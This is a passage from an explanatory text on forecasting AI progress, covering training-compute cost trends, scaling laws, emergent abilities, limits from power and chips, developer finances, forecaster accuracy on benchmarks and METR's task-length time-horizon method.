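In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) also projected the cost of continuing the trend in training compute, using the price of rented chips. If the trend had continued, a single model would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If the price of compute had halved every two years, the cost would have passed GDP only eleven months later. By the end of 2025, one model would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 had taken less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted.

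Lohn and Musser, like Carey, were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. But they also concluded that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in researchers rather than simply outspend their rivals on computing power. Since then, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Their calculation showed that the 3.4-month rate was unaffordable, but not how fast compute would grow afterwards. In March 2024, the think tank CNAS (2024) called even a six-month doubling time unsustainable. The final training run of a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, and developers later proved willing to spend much more.

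Slower growth only delays the budget problem. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI now puts the rate at 3.5-fold. If a leading run cost $50 million in early 2023, the cost would reach Carey's $20 billion in early 2030 at the lower rate and in early 2028 at the higher one.

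### What more compute buys

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers measure its error, or loss, as the average of −ln(p) over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they added compute:

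L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Under this power law, using ten times more compute reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The pattern held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and reports that nearly every study using this kind of formula finds an exponent of about 0.05.

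Developers also used the results to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same for long and short runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

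Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained a model a quarter the size, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction had the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.75 for small models and by four for the largest. Kaplan's smooth curve had therefore described a wasteful way of training, though this could not be seen from the curve itself.

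The newer formula separates the loss into three parts. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, it reads

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times more compute, split equally between model size and data, the loss would be 1.86, which is less than 4% lower. This means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

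Chinchilla's loss is only 0.25 above the floor, the lowest loss the formula allows. A run costing ten times as much removes 29% of that excess, so the return is better than the small drop in total loss suggests. The formula does not show whether the last few hundredths come from learning trivia or from learning to follow a mathematical proof.

The floor is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably worsened the fit. Their corrected floor is 1.82, and their refit still supported the advice to scale model and data equally.

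The choice of formula has little effect on short extrapolations but a large effect on long ones. For a successor to Chinchilla trained with a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's exponent predicts that the loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.37, well below either estimate of the floor. Hoffmann's formula predicts 1.78, and the corrected version predicts 1.86. As with the logistic curves, data from the early part of the curve barely constrain where it flattens. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local description of some experiments, not a universal theorem.

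### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using a formula that sets a floor on loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that shortly after training began, researchers fitted a curve to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They extended the curve by more than 13 doublings of compute to predict GPT-4's loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that they had kept out of the training data.

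OpenAI also predicted a more practical result, the share of problems that GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. Most predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Like Thompson with his chess program, OpenAI had measured how performance responded to the input before it extrapolated. But it published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had made others that failed.

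The loss prediction could not have told anyone which exams GPT-4 would pass. The same report compares it with its predecessor, GPT-3.5:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam for American lawyers | About the 10th percentile | About the 90th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC, marked from 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, marked from 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 | 30 |

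One new model ranked near the top in law, where its predecessor had ranked near the bottom, but it did no better in literature and slightly worse in a school mathematics contest.

### Sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By definition, nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models' scores. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Deep Ganguli and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that developers can predict that a larger model will be better in general, but not which abilities it will gain or when.

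Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were a product of the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a multi-step task is scored as correct only if every step is right, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per step still seems unable to do the task, while one that improves from 80% to 95% seems to have suddenly learned it. The apparent jump disappears if the model gets credit for each correct step.

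Coarse scoring explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the dispute and concludes that finer scoring smooths some curves but leaves jumps in others. In some experiments, models trained the same way from different random starting values split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks begins to improve only when the loss falls below a threshold.

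Schaeffer's argument offers forecasters less reassurance than it seems to. A program that is 90% correct is useless to someone who needs it to work, so the pass rate may be the measure that matters, even though it rises abruptly. Predicting the pass rate also requires small models that succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI's method for predicting HumanEval results covered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in many attempts. When small models always fail, forecasters have no success rate to extrapolate, as with the robot and the toolbox lid.

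### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. The scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on social media that "there is no wall".

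OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was expensive to run and not a clear advance in mathematics or coding, and OpenAI stopped offering it to outside developers that summer.

The disappointment does not show that the scaling laws failed. They had always implied that each tenfold increase in compute would reduce loss by a small amount, and the complaints were mostly about what the new models could do. The models may have predicted text exactly as well as the formula implied, even though customers saw little reason to pay more for them.

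By then OpenAI had already found another way to use compute. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, having it attempt problems many times and strengthening the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%. OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily each time the company multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning or the time allowed for reasoning.

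The gains spread well beyond one exam. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The gap may exaggerate the contribution of reasoning, because developers had less incentive to put their best work into non-reasoning models after seeing o1. Even so, the index is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress hit a wall in 2024.

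An earlier forecast went wrong in much the same way. CSET's *Scaling AI* projected how one model's pass rate on a test would rise with spending alone, reaching about 80% for a billion-dollar version and only 90% for a trillion-dollar version. People had already beaten both figures by using existing models more inventively.

The sceptics were partly right about pretraining but wrong about progress as a whole. This resembles the history of Alexander's airspeed record, except that reasoning models still start with pretraining and benefit when it improves. Someone who extrapolated general ability from the scaling of pretraining would have predicted the right direction, but partly for the wrong reason.

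The gains from reinforcement learning could also fade. It started with a tiny share of the training budget, so developers could increase its compute far faster than their total compute. Language models' training compute had likewise grown quickly while catching up with AlphaGo Zero's. By Grok 4, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. If the rapid scale-up produced most of the gains, progress should then slow. The ECI showed no slowdown by November 2026, more than a year after Grok 4.

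### Power, chips, data and latency

If both kinds of training depend on compute, it matters how much more of it developers can get. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
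| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits how much training fits into a run of a few months, because adding chips does not shorten the delays in each training step. The computation has to pass through the layers of the network in order, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin.

Epoch AI's study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Hoffmann and colleagues' table of the best balance between model size and data implies that such a run would need about a quadrillion tokens, roughly 700 times as many as Chinchilla used. Epoch AI thought that developers could find that many only by using images, audio and video as well as text. The upper end of its range for data depends heavily on how much a model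 can learn from these other media.

Training compute would have to grow about threefold a year to get from Grok 4 to a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030. The recent trend is faster, at fivefold a year. If it continued, the largest run would reach 3.5 × 10^30 operations, more than even the highest estimate of what the power supply could support. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard said current trends appeared set to continue through 2030, but by Epoch AI's earlier figures, growth in training compute would have to slow before then.

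The trend looks easier to sustain over the next two years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. If Meta used all of Hyperion to train one model for 200 days, the run would use about 2.6 × 10^28 operations. Growth of four to five times a year from Grok 4 would require between 1.6 and 2.8 × 10^28 by then. Hyperion alone could therefore provide almost enough computing to continue the trend into 2028, provided that Meta finishes it on time and does not need the chips for anything else.

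Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer, but this source of growth is running out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that leading runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but that runs much longer than a year are unlikely because the resulting models would be built on outdated methods and chips. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from 4.8 times a year to about 3.4 times.

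Developers can also increase training compute by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown only 2.5-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer and training compute still grows fivefold a year, the largest run's share of the supply must double every year. A developer using 2% of the world's AI chips would need 64% five years later. Lohn and Musser's objection to the 3.4-month trend also applies to this trend, although this one would take longer to reach its limit.

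### Who pays for it

Developers also have to pay for the compute. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in as much as it has committed to spend, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Quarterly growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though 47% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year.

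OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Two months are too few to establish a plateau, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. But the company can't pay for its expansion out of its earnings. Its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

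Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, and data centres supplied about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. These sales reflect what developers and their backers had already decided to buy. The main index of American chip stocks, which reflects what investors expect next, lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

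Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count capital investment among the more trustworthy inputs to a forecast, because it reflects informed bets by people with their own money at stake. This is reasonable, but investors have overbuilt before, in railways and telecoms for example, and in late 2026 they disagreed. A fall in share prices does not prove that AI spending was excessive, but it makes the next data centre harder to finance, and a company that loses more than it earns needs outside investors every year.

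Budgets matter so much because chips improve comparatively slowly. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If developers held their spending on each training run constant, compute would grow only at that rate, and a fivefold increase would take four years instead of one. Better training methods would partly offset the slowdown, perhaps more than in the past if AI speeds up research on them.

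## Forecasters against benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but most people want to know what the next model will be able to do. Since 2021 several organisations have asked forecasters to predict this, usually as a score on a named benchmark by a named date.

Older predictions about AI were hard to score. Checking a prediction of human-level AI meant waiting decades, whereas a benchmark forecast can come due within a year. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

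### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

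| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics with written answers | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

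The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to double, but the odds rose nearly fourteenfold. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

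Nobody could have extrapolated a trend, because researchers had tried only a few models on MATH. A prediction of no change would have been even less accurate than the forecasts. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at how much scores typically improve in the year after a benchmark appears. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to reasoning with hindsight, but forecasters could have made the same comparison in 2021.

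The size of the error also depended on Google publishing Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Forecasters did better the next year. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. The score would have been 93% if the odds of a correct answer had grown as fast as in the year before. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that his median forecast was slightly too high, but it was much closer than the 93% from extrapolation. He had combined past growth with estimates of how much particular improvements, such as larger models, would add. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was about as accurate as his.

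Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 superforecasters and subject experts predict threats to humanity and related trends, and try to persuade one another. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

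| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some superforecasters seem not to have followed the field closely. Steinhardt noted that in the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already reached 50.3%.

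The experts gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes, but this doesn't prove that they understood AI better. Experts in other subjects also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and there it made them less accurate. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who forecast well in the short run also held no consistent view of the long-run risks, so the scores are of little use in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

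FRI also compared forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which such rules predict well, so the trend rule's overall success doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI results.

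Since 2025, FRI has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040.

The panel underestimated AI progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

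The forecast was five years too slow, but that is less dramatic than it sounds because there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and that together they had solved three different problems. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

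The most complete test of forecasts by people who follow AI closely is a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media, to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario.

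The trend column is a separate calculation, explained below the table. Where two starting values appear, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

| Quantity | Start | Trend continued | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | No usable trend | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | No usable trend | 40% | 40.7% |
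| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 93% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 51% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: finding security flaws | 35% | 87% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $13–19 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | No usable trend | 2% | 0.625% |

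A score cannot exceed 100%, so for the three benchmarks with earlier data, the trend column extrapolates the odds of solving a task rather than the score. On Cybench, the best model solved 17.5% of tasks in August 2024 and 35% by the end of the year. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached 87% by the end of 2025. The other two trends start from 33% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and 12% on OSWorld in April 2024.

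The forecasters beat this simple trend on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld but not on Cybench. Some respondents called Cybench difficult but didn't use its recent scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking. But the trend is based on only two data points for each benchmark. Including o3 would have put its forecast for SWE-bench Verified above 99%, further from the outcome than the forecasters' 88%.

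They did worse on revenue, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given $13–19 billion from the correct start, but it grew 4.8-fold. Continuing the trend as respondents understood it would therefore have been about as wrong as their median forecast.

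Public concern rose much less than the forecasters expected, and a prediction of no change would have been more accurate. The group expected rapid progress, and its forecasts were roughly right about benchmarks, too low for customer spending and too high for public concern. Social effects evidently do not grow at a fixed rate as capability scores rise.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy level would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the question about it.

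### Early results for 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people work (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The results will not be complete until the year ends, but some other forecasts for 2026 have already failed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's forecasts for the longest software task a model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

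Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, also made forecasts for 2026 that turned out too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she concedes that her forecast of the 50% time horizon looked too conservative by early March. In January she had expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $110 billion in December. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue plus OpenAI's annualized revenue for late November is already about $118 billion, without xAI. Repeating the growth of 2025 would give $146 billion, and the December total could still be higher or lower than that.

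Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts from the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress, and that AI experts had come closer but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and he estimated that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Todd's own March 2025 extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026 was also too low.

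Forecasters have not always tended to underestimate AI progress. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, published in July 2021, before Steinhardt's contest. That analysis found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The later run of underestimates comes from a few years in which scores on several fast-moving benchmarks rose together, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

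The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made one forecast by straightforward extrapolation, of when AI systems would match superforecasters. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, compares the two using the Brier score. This measures the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In 2025 the best model in the sample scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that rate in a straight line put parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

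The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, and FRI relied on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving systems were being compared with a fixed human score. FRI acknowledges this weakness and planned a new human round for that autumn. If the comparison is fair, a straight-line extrapolation predicted parity to within a few months.

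### Forecasting events

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018. Many are about company deals and government decisions, which lack the frequent, mostly upward movement of benchmark scores. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

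Someone who bet against every prediction, winning whenever it did not come fully true, would have won 36 of 69 bets. The forecasters deliberately chose unusual events, so a hit rate near one half may reflect real skill. They gave no probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether they were overconfident.

In the State of AI Report's breakdown of its predictions up to 2024, those about industry scored 75% with half credit, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38% each. Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, which happened in 2022. The 2023 report predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training one model, which also happened after the deadline.

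They also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall away because the robots had not found a market, but investors kept investing. The forecast depended on how investors would react to the robots' weaknesses, which neither benchmarks nor production counts measured.

### What distorts the results

When a benchmark is nearly saturated, large forecasting errors can look small. SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 only seven points below the median forecast, but models failed on 19% of tasks when forecasters had expected 12%, a failure rate more than 50% higher. Faulty questions can also put the practical limit below 100%, and separate analyses estimate that 5–10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Once models pass most of a test, further scores are a poor measure of their progress. According to a May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the classic reasoning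 benchmarks are dead, and new ones will have to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the machines.

Benchmark designers respond to saturation by choosing tasks that current models fail. A new benchmark therefore tends to start near the bottom of its curve, where large improvements in a model barely change the score. Forecasters who assume this slow pace is normal will underestimate later gains. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. Forecasters in 2021 would have had much less room to underestimate scores on older, nearly saturated tests.

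A forecast's accuracy can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the models. The official MATH result for June 2023 excluded calculators. Two months later, GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code, nearly 15 points above the official record. RE-Bench has seven tasks, but its final score for 2025 came from a model tested on only five. Some respondents had predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is higher than the estimated maximum.

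The wording of one LEAP survey question mixed respondents' beliefs about AI progress with their beliefs about how accurate the panel would be, according to a summary of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood.

Correct forecasts on several benchmarks may also reflect a single correct judgment. When OpenAI announced o3, the highest known scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both jumped. A forecaster who expected reasoning models to keep improving would have done well on most of the AI Digest benchmarks.

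Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public records can support trend forecasts. The audit covered 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had figures for both training compute and time horizon, which are needed to predict one from the other. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, while none of the 35 with openly available weights had a METR time horizon.

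The records also depend heavily on METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). These results share many tasks and methods, so an error in METR's procedure could affect them all. Costa treats this as a reason for other organisations to run overlapping measurements, not as a criticism of METR.

Replacing a benchmark with a new version can change the measured trend even if the models have not changed. Seven systems were tested on both the first version of METR's time-horizon test and its successor. Costa estimates that each doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a time horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double every five months on the new one. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would require about 31 systems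 tested on both versions.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Forecasters could avoid some of these problems if they could follow progress from an easy benchmark to a harder one. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

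score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is high when the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of the others.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks. The formula would fit equally well if every value shifted or stretched together, so the team fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses the same method with different units.

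The dates of the models play no part in the fit, yet the best models' capability rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 5 and the best model's capability keeps rising at that rate:

| Years from reaching 50% | Capability relative to difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two before | −1.10 | 0.4% |
| One before | −0.55 | 6% |
| At 50% | 0 | 50% |
| One after | +0.55 | 94% |
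| Two after | +1.10 | 99.6% |

Perfectly steady progress produces test scores that start very low, rise sharply, then level off near the maximum. The rise from 6% to 50% closely resembles what happened on MATH. But the next MATH record was 69.6%, well short of the 94% that steady progress would have produced, so steady progress cannot be the whole explanation. Google had trained Minerva on an unusually large amount of mathematical text, and the next record-holder did not simply build on the resulting gain.

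The method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. If developers shift their effort from one kind of task to another, the index may change because of which benchmarks it includes.

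The fit is less reliable for new benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would overestimate how long models will take to master the benchmark. The overall trend is less affected because it draws on many tests.

Ho and colleagues extended their line three years, to October 2028. This adds 1.65 units, about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The straight line makes such a forecast easier to state and check than a prediction for one benchmark.

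## The length of tasks AI can finish

METR measures progress by the length of tasks AI can finish, based on the time a human expert needs to complete them. This is a more familiar unit than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no everyday meaning. Unlike a test score, this "time horizon" has no maximum, so the trend can continue past the point where a benchmark would be saturated. Forecasters have extended the trend to working weeks, months and years.

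### From task times to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as two hours.
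2. Each model attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Software scores most attempts, and human reviewers check any that look like cheating.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
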